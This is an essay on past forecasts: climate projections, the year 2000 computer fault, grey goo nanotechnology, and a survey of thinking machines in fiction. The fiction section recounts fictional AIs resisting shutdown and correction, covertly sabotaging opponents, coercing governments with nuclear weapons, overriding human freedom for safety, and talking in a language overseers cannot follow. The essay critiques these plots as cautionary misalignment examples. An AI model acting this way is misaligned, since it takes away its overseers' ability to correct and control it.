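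Other scientists soon published numerical projections of warming. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared projections from 1970 onward with observed temperatures up to 2017. Their main analysis covers 17 projections. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming was within the margin of error. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

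A projection can fail this test because the scientists misunderstood how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because they guessed wrongly how much gas people would emit. To separate the two errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with forcing, the change in the earth's energy balance in watts per square meter. They divided the temperature change by the change in forcing from human activity, then multiplied the result by 3.7, which is roughly the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. This gives the warming that each model implies for a doubling. If forcing rose by 1 watt per square meter and the temperature by 0.5 °C, for example, the answer would be 1.85 °C. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

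The most famous climate projection dates from 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen presented three scenarios to Congress. The one he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. Much of the error came from expecting too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes ozone-damaging chemicals. Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut back many of those chemicals, and they largely did. Forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming, rose 27 percent faster in his scenario than in reality. Correcting for that difference reduces the overestimate to about a fifth, which is within the margin of error.

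Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made their projections too hot, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too cool. The two mistakes nearly canceled out. But these scientists were projecting warming when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so they were not just extending a recent trend. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, works on climate models himself and might be expected to defend them. But the data and code are public, so skeptics can repeat the analysis, according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists.

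The study tests only the average temperature at the earth's surface. Some climate warnings that went further were much less accurate. In 2009 former American vice president Al Gore cited research suggesting that the Arctic Ocean might lose nearly all its summer ice within five to seven years. The ice has shrunk a great deal since then, but it still covers millions of square kilometers every September.

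### Faster and larger in fiction

Warming of about a fifth of a degree per decade is hard to turn into a plot. In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), melting ice shuts down the ocean currents that warm the North Atlantic, and within days a new ice age buries New York. Scientists do expect warming to weaken these currents, but the change would take decades or longer, and no storm could freeze people where they stand, as happens in the film.

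David Brin's novel *Earth* (1990) depicts a slower decline. In his world of 2038, rising seas have created a floating nation of refugees, and heat and crowding wear everyone down. But these problems are the background to a main plot about a faster danger, an artificial black hole that has fallen into the planet and may consume it.

Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) begins with a heat wave in India in 2025 that kills about twenty million people. An American aid worker survives it in a lake full of the dead. The cause of death is realistic. People cool themselves by sweating, but in very hot and humid air sweat cannot evaporate fast enough, and even a healthy person resting in the shade may die within hours. The death toll is far higher than in real heat waves, though. The European heat wave of 2003, one of the deadliest on record, killed about 70,000 people. Robinson's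 characters also respond to the crisis, whereas hardly anyone in *Make Room! Make Room!* finds a way to grow more food. India sprays dust into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight, central banks pay companies to leave fuel in the ground, and by the end of the novel carbon dioxide levels are falling.

### Why the warming forecast did better

Scientists had measured the mechanism behind global warming long before anyone could detect the warming. In 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall began laboratory experiments showing that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and since 1958 instruments on a Hawaiian mountain have recorded the steady rise of carbon dioxide in the air. Ehrlich also had measurements, of births, deaths and harvests, but no law of nature connected them to a famine in the 1970s. His prediction relied on the mistaken assumption that farmers could not raise their yields quickly.

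Both forecasts could be checked as time passed. The climate models of the 1960s implied that the upper atmosphere would cool while the surface warmed, a pattern that a brighter sun would not cause, and satellite and balloon measurements later showed it. Ehrlich's claims about India were at least as easy to check, and they had begun to fail within three years. In the revised edition, he moved the famines to "the 1970s and 1980s", and in 2009, according to the Washington Examiner, he said the book's most serious flaw might be that it was too optimistic. Schneider, by contrast, explained his error in print within a few years. He and a colleague had published a 1971 estimate with far too little warming, one of the two projections that failed both of Hausfather's tests. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) describes Ehrlich as a giant of population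 biology, so a lack of scientific training does not explain his errors.

Hansen did not know how much people would emit, so he gave Congress three scenarios, and anyone can now run his model with the actual emissions. Ehrlich, by contrast, insisted that nothing could prevent a large rise in the death rate, so his forecast depended on how billions of farmers and parents would behave.

Forecasts of the harm from warming are less reliable than forecasts of the warming itself because, much like Ehrlich's forecasts, they depend on what people do. A cyclone in November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country later built concrete shelters and a warning system, and when a storm of similar strength struck in 2007, it killed a few thousand.

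## The year 2000 computer fault and self-replicating nanotechnology

In the late 1990s many governments and companies feared that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because their programs could not distinguish that year from 1900. Some technologists also feared microscopic machines that would copy themselves without limit and consume every living thing. Both fears faded within a few years. Nobody built the microscopic machines, and programmers repaired many of the faulty computers before the deadline. The danger from the rest was much smaller than people had thought.

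### Two digits for the year

Early programmers usually stored only the last two digits of a year, because memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s and a punched card had room for eighty characters. The shortcut works as long as every date falls in the same century. In 1999, a computer calculates the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99, which gives 34. A year later, it subtracts 65 from 0 and gets −65. It may also reject a credit card that expires in "00" as a century out of date.

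*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes one early mistake from 1992, when a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had stored her birth year as 88. Thomas also quotes Alan Greenspan, the head of the US Federal Reserve, who had written programs with two-digit years and never imagined anyone would still be using them decades later.

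Programmers could repair a system by expanding every year to four digits, but they had to make the same change in every file and every connected system. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for interpreting them, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the problem until the end of the chosen period. Finding all the dates was often harder than correcting them. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the fault, once addressed sixty computing directors from one large British group. None of them was confident that they could rebuild the company's main programs without introducing errors.

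### What people expected

The most frightening forecasts concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside elevators, medical devices and power stations. The New York Review of Books put their number at about 50 billion. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, which would have meant at least a billion failures. Nobody could inspect them all, and a failure in one place might spread because telephone networks and power companies depended on each other.

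Few experts claimed to know what would happen. Robert Bennett, the Utah senator who chaired a special committee on the fault, said in June 1998 that it might be "a bump in the road" or might start a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer security researcher Anderson (1999) recalls giving his colleagues at Cambridge University rough odds in July 1998, with a 5 percent chance of serious disruption in Britain, such as a national power failure lasting more than two days, and a 20 percent chance of no measurable economic damage. He had bought a secluded house with a well and a wood stove in 1996, partly because of the fault.

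Survivalists stored water and canned food for what they called "the end of the world as we know it", and some religious groups gave the date an apocalyptic meaning. In the American television film *Y2K*, broadcast in November 1999, the date change blacks out the east coast and brings a nuclear power plant close to meltdown.

### The repairs and the failures

Nobody knows exactly what the year 2000 repairs cost. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates run as high as $500 billion. Repairing a line of code cost one or two dollars in 1996, but automated tools later reduced this to a few cents.

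The work uncovered some serious faults. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, and they shut the reactor down. The British defense ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When Chrysler tried the same test at a car factory, the security system locked everyone in or out.

Some failures still occurred. A faulty repair prevented American intelligence agencies from processing spy satellite data for two and a half hours. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a video store in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for a hundred years. The most harmful failure that Thomas describes was in England, where a hospital computer system miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome as a result, and staff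 told some women at high risk that they needed no further testing.

Thomas also lists fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. This is doubtful, at least for the United States. Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected reports of failures for *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) and found only minor faults at seven American nuclear plants, none of them in safety systems. But the committee thought that many failures had gone unreported. Thirty-two countries officially reported none, although reliable news services had described failures in many of them.

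### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Countries that spent little on repairs provide the best test of whether the repairs were needed. Before 2000, Anderson noticed that large British companies such as BT and Unilever were each spending hundreds of millions, while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He concluded that the two groups could not both be right.

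The economist John Quiggin was one of the few public skeptics in Australia before 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) relies mainly on evidence from Italy, whose official committee on the fault did not meet until February 1999. A British business group advised travelers to stay away from the country. In January 2000 the courts in Naples and Venice had computer trouble, a court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and about twenty small towns reported problems, but no essential service broke down. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on the fault was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems it would have been better to wait and fix whatever failed.

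Defenders of the repairs answer that Italy did carry out some. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up to coordinate the work, compared countries' spending per telephone line, using the number of lines as a rough measure of how many computers each country had. The United States spent $195 per line in 1999 and Italy $97. But these figures cover only one year, and Americans had started much earlier. Dividing the whole $100 billion by the same number of lines raises the American figure to about $580. Italy did spend money on repairs, but probably much less than half as much per line as the United States.

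Bulgaria is harder for the defenders to explain. It spent only $2 per line, compared with $318 in Sweden, and the only Bulgarian failure on the Senate committee's list is a loss of some internet servers shortly after midnight. Bulgaria depended less on computers than Sweden did, but it had been a major computer manufacturer for the Soviet bloc and still had plenty of old machines.

The committee suggested several reasons why unprepared countries did so well. These countries started when the tools were cheap, multinational companies repaired their own foreign branches, and many organizations set their clocks back or kept staff ready to work by hand. Manufacturers also corrected equipment they sold worldwide. Quiggin replies that if it was so easy to benefit from other people's work, Australia should have waited too. This is fair for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because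 somebody had to develop the tools and corrections first. Free corrections from manufacturers, however, could not help an Italian company whose staff had written its payroll program. Such programs must have been repaired late or failed without causing much trouble.

The reliability of embedded chips explains much of the outcome. By the last months of 1999, tests suggested that only 0.001 percent of them would fail, at least two thousand times fewer than experts had forecast. A chip that loses the date whenever someone changes its battery cannot depend heavily on knowing the date. The power stations and telephone networks of unprepared countries were therefore never in as much danger as people had feared.

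Anderson reached a similar conclusion about ordinary organizations three weeks before January 2000. His university had surveyed the equipment in more than a hundred departments and colleges and found no faults that would have seriously harmed the university if left alone until January. But manufacturers had already supplied corrections for its most expensive machines, including medical scanners, so the survey does not show that repairs were unnecessary.

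Quiggin also explains why organizations spent too much. A manager who recommended waiting would save the company some money if nothing failed, but might be fired or lose a lawsuit if something did. A manager who recommended checking everything was safe either way, because if nothing failed, they could credit the repairs. This explains why even microwave ovens had to pass inspection, but it does not show that the Swedish reactor or the missiles were sound.

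Thomas sold repair services and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen, so both have reasons to defend their positions. No government carefully compared the costs with the benefits, so neither has a proper study to rely on. They disagree less than they seem to. In an exchange with readers below the blog post *Y2K*, 25 years later, Quiggin accepted that it had been important to fix systems that depended on correct dates. The repairs probably prevented serious trouble in banking, payrolls and some industrial plants, but civilization was never likely to collapse. People who remember only the quiet New Year may think all of the work was needless, because successful repairs left nothing to see.

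### Machines that copy themselves

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described self-replicating nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Nanotechnology deals with structures measured in nanometers, or billionths of a meter. Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would hold molecules in position so that they bonded exactly where a designer wanted. He pointed out that cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. He thought assemblers could make almost anything, from rocket engines to devices that repair the human body.

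A single assembler would be far too slow to make anything large, so Drexler suggested that assemblers first build more assemblers. If each took a thousand seconds to copy itself, their number would double every thousand seconds, like the neutrons in Szilard's chain reaction, and after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. Unless they ran out of materials first, they would outweigh the earth in less than two days.

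Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones might spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." He called this the "gray goo" problem, now usually spelled "grey goo", though he noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, assumed that such machines could be built and calculated in 2000 that replication this fast would give off enough heat for people to notice. He estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the earth by only about 4 °C would need some twenty months to consume all life, which might leave time to fight them.

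### Bill Joy and "Prey"

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much wider audience. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, three months after the predicted computer collapse did not happen. Joy worried about robotics and genetic engineering as well as nanotechnology. He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but that small groups or even individuals might misuse these new technologies with little more than knowledge and a computer. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine might also make copies of itself.

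Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He cited biological weapons as a precedent, because the United States had renounced them in 1969 and an international treaty banned them a few years later. The example also shows how hard relinquishment is to enforce, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

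Michael Crichton turned the fear into a thriller, *Prey* (2002). A company in the Nevada desert makes swarms of tiny flying cameras for the military, using bacteria to produce the parts. A swarm gets loose, reproduces and evolves. Its software imitates predators, so it begins to hunt animals and people. Jack Forman, an unemployed programmer who helped write the software, finds that his wife is involved and tries to destroy the swarms.

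Crichton opened the novel with an essay that treated the danger as real, but the physicist Freeman Dyson noticed a basic mistake. Air slows small flying objects more than large ones, and Dyson calculated that machines of this size could move no faster than about a tenth of an inch per second, far too slowly to chase anyone. Crichton's swarms also depend on bacteria and on software that learns, so they combine all three of Joy's fears and are not quite Drexler's grey goo.

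### The objections and the papers of 2004

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that nobody could build an assembler. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms per second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of material, so the plan depended on self-replication. He gave two reasons why it would fail. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once, but its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they were moving would bond to them.

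Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and other molecular machines in cells guide reactions without them. Smalley replied that enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. In their final exchange, in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children and promised that there would be "no such monster as the self-replicating mechanical nanobot of your dreams."

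Smalley showed that assemblers would be much harder to build than Drexler's readers might suppose, but he did not prove them impossible. Bacteria copy themselves, so self-replication breaks no law of nature. But bacteria need water and suitable food, and they compete with organisms that have evolved for billions of years. Nobody had shown that a machine made of harder materials could get its energy and materials from whatever it found outdoors, let alone outcompete living things.

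The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology in 2003, after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-replicating machines were possible. The academies were more concerned that tiny manufactured particles, which already existed, might harm people who breathed them in. They recommended that regulators treat these particles as new chemicals, and that nobody deliberately release them into the environment until scientists knew more.

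In the same year Drexler withdrew much of his own warning. He and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004) that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators. A small factory could contain molecular machines fixed in place, like the equipment on an assembly line. These machines could make parts for another factory, so production could still grow quickly, but they could not operate on their own because they would need special chemicals and outside instructions. Building grey goo would therefore take a difficult, deliberate effort and bring little benefit. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on dangerous replicators, but they worried more about countries competing to make new weapons with the same technology.

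People stopped worrying about grey goo without having had to prevent it. Nobody has built even the safe factory that Phoenix and Drexler described, so their argument is as untested as the original fear. Joy's warnings about robotics and genetics have aged better. The robotics warning resembles the later argument about AI, which does not depend on assemblers. In genetics, a small Canadian team announced in 2017 that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA it had ordered by mail.

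In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* that closely resembles Drexler's. They warned against creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody has made any, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. But they could base their warning on real bacteria and known features of immune systems, whereas Drexler had to guess at the abilities of an entirely new machine. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, which is what Joy meant by relinquishment.

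## Thinking machines in fiction from 1863 to the present

In 1863, more than a century before Drexler described assemblers that copy themselves, a sheep farmer in New Zealand argued that machines were evolving and would eventually rule people. Writers returned to the idea during every later wave of fear. Stories about thinking machines never replaced those about socialism, war, the bomb or pollution, and many writers combined them, such as by putting a computer in charge of nuclear missiles. The machines rebel in some stories and cause harm in others by doing exactly what people asked.

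### Butler's evolving machines

Samuel Butler read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after moving from England to New Zealand to raise sheep. On June 13, 1863, he published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". He began by noting how quickly machines had developed, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He thought that machines evolved according to their usefulness to people, much as living things evolve by natural selection. He suggested that clocks might one day die out, as prehistoric reptiles had, and leave only watches.

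Engineers were also giving machines more power to regulate themselves. Butler expected this power to become the machines' equivalent of human intellect, and people to become the inferior race. He thought machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them well because they needed people to fuel, repair and build them. People would lose this protection if machines ever learned to reproduce without help, which people were already working toward because they thought it was in their interest.

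Butler proposed destroying all machines at once because people relied on them more every day. If readers thought this impossible, he added, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

The last step is unfair because it treats the obvious objection as further proof. People cannot give up wheat either, but few conclude that wheat controls them. The argument is also weak because breeders who select animals for usefulness get tamer ones, so human selection ought to make machines more obedient.

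Butler dealt with this second problem in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. In a later preface, he recalled that the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote. It grew into three chapters, which summarize a treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. According to the treatise, machines have preyed on people's "grovelling preference" for material over spiritual interests. An improved machine benefits whoever owns it, so people keep improving machines even if their descendants become weak and helpless as a result. This version is much stronger because it does not require machines to want anything. Butler also argued that a machine need not reproduce unaided. He pointed out that red clover cannot reproduce without bees, and that other machines already made most of the machines in use.

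It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's (2020) history of self-reproducing machines, reports that scholars disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin or criticizing him. In 1865 Butler published another letter, which treated machines as extra limbs that had improved the people who used them. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, referred to Butler in a 1951 talk in which he said that machines might eventually take control. Turing took an image from Butler but gave his own reason, which was that a machine able to learn would soon outstrip its teachers.

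### Eliot and Reade

The novelist George Eliot, in *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), wrote a comic dialogue on the same subject. Her narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and throws out the light ones, and wonders whether "steely organisms" will replace humanity. His friend Trost answers that machines are slaves that depend on people, so that "When we cease, they cease." The narrator doubts this because every new invention has effects its inventor did not foresee, and a machine might one day find its own fuel, repair itself and reproduce, by design or by accident. People would by then have grown "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" from having nothing to do, and would die out. The machines would replace them without hatred or any other feeling.

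Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could have come up with the idea independently, since she knew Darwin and had read his book within days of its publication. She may not have believed it, however. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the piece as a parody of the way people argue about the future. The narrator jumps from a machine that weighs coins to the end of the species, while Trost promises that everyone will be free to contemplate the stars. Small is surely right about the tone, since at the end the narrator says of his own premises that "Nobody really holds them." Still, his reply to Trost is a good one, because the machines he describes would not depend on people, and that dependence was what made Butler's machines kind. In 1879 Eliot could work out the argument for human extinction by machines without expecting it to frighten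 anyone.

Reginald Colebrooke Reade, an English architect who wrote as William Grove, turned the idea into adventure stories. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888), an engineer builds a locomotive that fuels itself by grabbing trees from beside the track, and soon telegraph poles too. After its inventor's death, it also feeds incautious people into its firebox, according to RogerBW's blog review *A Mexican Mystery, W Grove* (2026). In the sequel, *The Wreck of a World* (1889), the locomotive has spread consciousness to other engines. They revolt, and by 1950 they have driven humanity out of the continental United States. The heroes escape to Hawaii, where they found a utopia.

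The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Grove, William* entry calls the sequel an extremely early story of machines in revolt. The first book came out in the same year as *Looking Backward*. Bellamy's novel was a bestseller, but Reade's are now so obscure that RogerBW calls the first "basically impossible to find". The fear of machines was present from the start of the period, but very few people can have got it from Reade's novels.

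### Workers who revolt

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* opened in Czechoslovakia in January 1921 and was available in thirty languages by 1923. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labor. In the play, an island factory makes robots from artificial living matter rather than metal and leaves out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as feelings and the ability to have children. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that they will make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. *Issues in Science and Technology* compares his sales talk to Elon Musk's when Musk introduced Tesla's humanoid robot in 2022.

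Ten years later, workers have rioted against the robots, governments have armed robots as soldiers, and women have stopped having children. Domin's wife Helena pities the robots and persuades one of the factory's scientists, Dr. Gall, to make some of them more human, as HiLobrow's *Radium Age 100 (58)* recounts. Those robots come to despise their masters. When robots worldwide rise up and surround the factory, the managers plan to trade the secret formula for their lives, but they discover that Helena has burned the only copy, hoping that people would have children again without robots. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. They cannot make more of themselves without the formula, which he cannot rediscover. In the last scene, two of the newest robots fall in love, and he sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

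Čapek made it difficult to say who caused the disaster. Gall blames himself, but he altered only a few hundred of the many millions of robots. The commercial director blames the customers who kept ordering them. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* points out that humanity was doomed before the revolt, because people had become as mechanical as their products and could no longer reproduce. On this reading, Domin's idea of efficiency had already begun the destruction that the robots complete.

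More than almost any other work about machines, the play fits the claim that such fears reflect social stress. It appeared about three years after the Bolshevik revolution, and its robots issue a manifesto. In *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, Tobias Higbie traces how the robot changed from a figure of workers' revolution in the early 1920s into a symbol of unemployment caused by technology in the 1930s. The same character could therefore stand for whatever people feared about work at the time. Čapek wrote in 1923 that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". His plot also contains an idea about artificial minds, that a worker good enough to replace people in every job may come to want what people want. He offers no evidence for this, and most of his first audiences argued about other things.

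### Orders followed too well

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take over people's lives without rebelling. Underhill, who sells household robots in a small American town, discovers new competitors, sleek black humanoids that will do anything for anybody. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They soon put him out of business and rebuild his house with doors that only a humanoid can open. They forbid his wife to cook because knives and stoves are dangerous, and his daughter gives up the violin because they play so much better. They also consider driving, sports and scientific research too risky for people. They give anyone who remains unhappy a drug or a brain operation.

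Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. His discoveries on a distant planet had led to terrible weapons and a war that few survived. He built the humanoids to protect people from themselves, and controlled them all from one central machine. Because he no longer trusted human beings, he made sure that none could ever tamper with it. When he saw the results and tried to change the Directive, the humanoids guarded it against him too. His last attempt, made from Underhill's garage, fails. The humanoids then operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and grateful. On the way home, Underhill hastily assures his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy.

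The story describes misalignment long before anyone used the word that way. The humanoids understand the Directive correctly and never want power, but the Directive does not mention freedom, so they disregard it whenever it conflicts with safety. Sledge's decisive mistake was to make the machines impossible to correct, which he did because he was afraid of people. Otherwise he would have corrected the badly worded Directive when he noticed the problem, and there would have been no catastrophe. Williamson later said that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him think about inventions that begin with good intentions and end badly.

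The film *M3GAN*, released in American cinemas in January 2023, starts from the same premise. A toy designer builds a lifelike doll for her orphaned niece and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. The doll kills the neighbor's dog, then the neighbor, and causes the death of a boy who bullied the girl. When the designer tries to shut it down, it fights back. By then it behaves like an ordinary movie villain, making threats and enjoying cruelty. Williamson's humanoids stay polite to the end, which is more frightening and more consistent with the premise.

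### Rules that conflict

Isaac Asimov's robots obey three laws, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Robots Are Coming! (They’re Already Here)* suggests that Asimov needed the laws because his world of robots would have been too frightening without them. Asimov himself explained that he was tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers, and that he assumed engineers would build safeguards into robots as they do with other dangerous tools.

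Isaac Asimov built stories around puzzles created by his laws of robotics. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to robots. Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened its instinct to protect itself, and the order was weak because one of the men gave it casually. Speedy approaches the pool until the danger outweighs the order, then backs away until the order outweighs the danger. It ends up circling at the distance where the two balance, babbling as if drunk, while the men's equipment starts to fail. One of them walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the law against letting humans come to harm overrides the other two.

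In J. J. Connington's "Danger in the Dark Cave" (1938), the trouble begins when a scientist gives a thinking machine the ability to defend itself, according to the reviewer Anthony G. Williams.

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) goes much further than "Runaround". Four Machines run the world economy. Each generation of robots has designed the next, so no person can check their work in detail. When small errors appear, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that the Machines are making them on purpose, to remove their opponents from positions of influence. They do this because people would suffer if anyone shut the Machines down. The Machines have extended the law against harming a person into a duty to protect humanity as a whole, and humanity has lost control of its future without open conflict.

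This is nearly the situation in "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published within three years of Asimov's story. Williamson treats it as a nightmare, but Asimov's Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because the Machines will prevent wars and depressions. Asimov's plots depend on words like "harm" being open to interpretation, and in this story the robots interpret them. His fiction therefore doesn't prove that three good rules make a robot safe.

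### Computers in charge of weapons

During the Cold War, writers on both sides imagined weapons that improve themselves. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another of Taylor and Dorin's chapters, describes two similar stories. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), Western forces build killer robots for a long war with the East and leave them to reproduce on their own. The robots begin to design new models that look human. In the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor releases small metal crabs that build copies of themselves and compete for scrap, hoping to breed a better weapon. When the metal runs out, a large crab kills him for his metal teeth. His experiment selected for crabs that find metal, and neither plot needs a machine that hates people.

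In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), Charles Forbin builds a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control America's nuclear missiles. He seals it against enemy interference, which also prevents him from interfering. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian, and the two begin to exchange information in a language their designers cannot follow. When the governments cut the connection, the computers use their missiles to force the governments to restore it. The machines then join together and take over the world, promising an end to war. Rival AI systems also strike a bargain in the scenario "AI 2027", which forecasters published in 2025.

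Jones's idea resembles the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which nobody can switch off. The designers of both machines remove human judgment because they do not trust it in a crisis, which leaves them no way to correct a mistake. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem gave the plot a different ending in *Golem XIV* (1981). The American military spends a fortune on a supercomputer to plan its strategy, but the computer loses interest in war and lectures scientists on philosophy. Lem thought a mind far above the human level might have concerns that had little to do with ruling anyone.

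*The Terminator* (1984) made the defense computer famous. A soldier from the future explains that the military trusted a computer network to run everything, and the network decided in a microsecond to exterminate humanity. It started a nuclear war and built robots to hunt down the survivors. For most of the film, one of those robots, sent back to 1984, chases the future mother of the human leader to kill her. The film came out less than a year after *The Day After*, and its images of a ruined Los Angeles reflect the fear of nuclear war as much as the fear of computers. It gives the network almost no motive beyond seeing all people as a threat. The 1991 sequel adds that the network's operators had panicked and tried to switch it off.

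Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* puts *The Terminator* in a long line of films about robots that set out to destroy humanity, beginning with the Italian film *The Mechanical Man* (1921). The list is too broad, since a criminal steers the Italian robot by remote control. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is more like *The Terminator* because, forty years later, the danger is again an AI with control of nuclear missiles. The AI, called the Entity, began as an American cyberweapon. It seizes the nuclear arsenals of one country after another, and the American president has to decide whether to attack the other countries before she loses control of her own arsenal.

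### Dependence and decay

Butler's other worry, that machines would make people helpless, led to quieter stories. Forster, whose Machine breaks down and whose users die as a result, acknowledged Butler's influence. In "The Machine" (1935), John W. Campbell, who later edited Asimov and Williamson at *Astounding*, describes a race that has built a thinking machine and told it to design better versions of itself. The machine ends up supplying everything they need, and they grow stupid and quarrelsome and worship it as a god. It leaves the planet so that they will learn to look after themselves. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, Campbell's machine understands that its help is doing harm.

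S. Fowler Wright had been less hopeful in "Automata" (1929), where machines learn to design their own offspring and humanity dies out. Like Butler, he could think of only one way to prevent this, a war destructive enough to wipe out the machinery, even though he was writing eleven years after the First World War.

In the Pixar film *WALL·E* (2008), people have left an earth buried in garbage and live on a spaceship, so fat and comfortable that they can hardly stand. HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019) calls the film a version of Forster's parable with a happy ending. The film also combines the fear of machines with the fear of waste. The ship's autopilot stops the passengers from going home, but only because it is following an old order from the company that built it.

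Stories about people growing dependent on machines need the least new technology. Butler had only steam engines to go by, and people can lose skills to machines that aren't conscious. The warnings in these stories are also the hardest to test, because people who use machines lose some skills and gain others, and people live much longer now than in 1863.

### Four hopes and four fears

The most systematic survey of these stories is by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They examined about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. To learn which ideas about AI circulate in the English-speaking West, they concentrated on well-known works of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries rather than drawing a random sample. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear.

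Cave and Dihal pair four hopes about AI with four fears. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, perhaps forever, but fear that they would stop being human in the process. They hope to live without work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy every desire, including the desire for company, but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They hope for power over their enemies, but fear that the machines will rise up against them. In Cave and Dihal's account, which side of each pair comes true depends on whether people keep control of the machines. In *R.U.R.*, Domin offers people a life of ease but makes them obsolete, and the governments that arm his robots want dominance but get an uprising.

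The pairs explain why the same invention appears in both utopias and dystopias. They are less useful for judging a danger, because they sort stories by what people wanted rather than by what went wrong. *R.U.R.* and *Colossus* both end in an uprising, but resentful workers cause it in *R.U.R.* and a computer that nobody can switch off causes it in *Colossus*, so an engineer would need a different remedy for each. The survey also cannot show how common each fear is in fiction as a whole, since famous stories tend to have dramatic villains.

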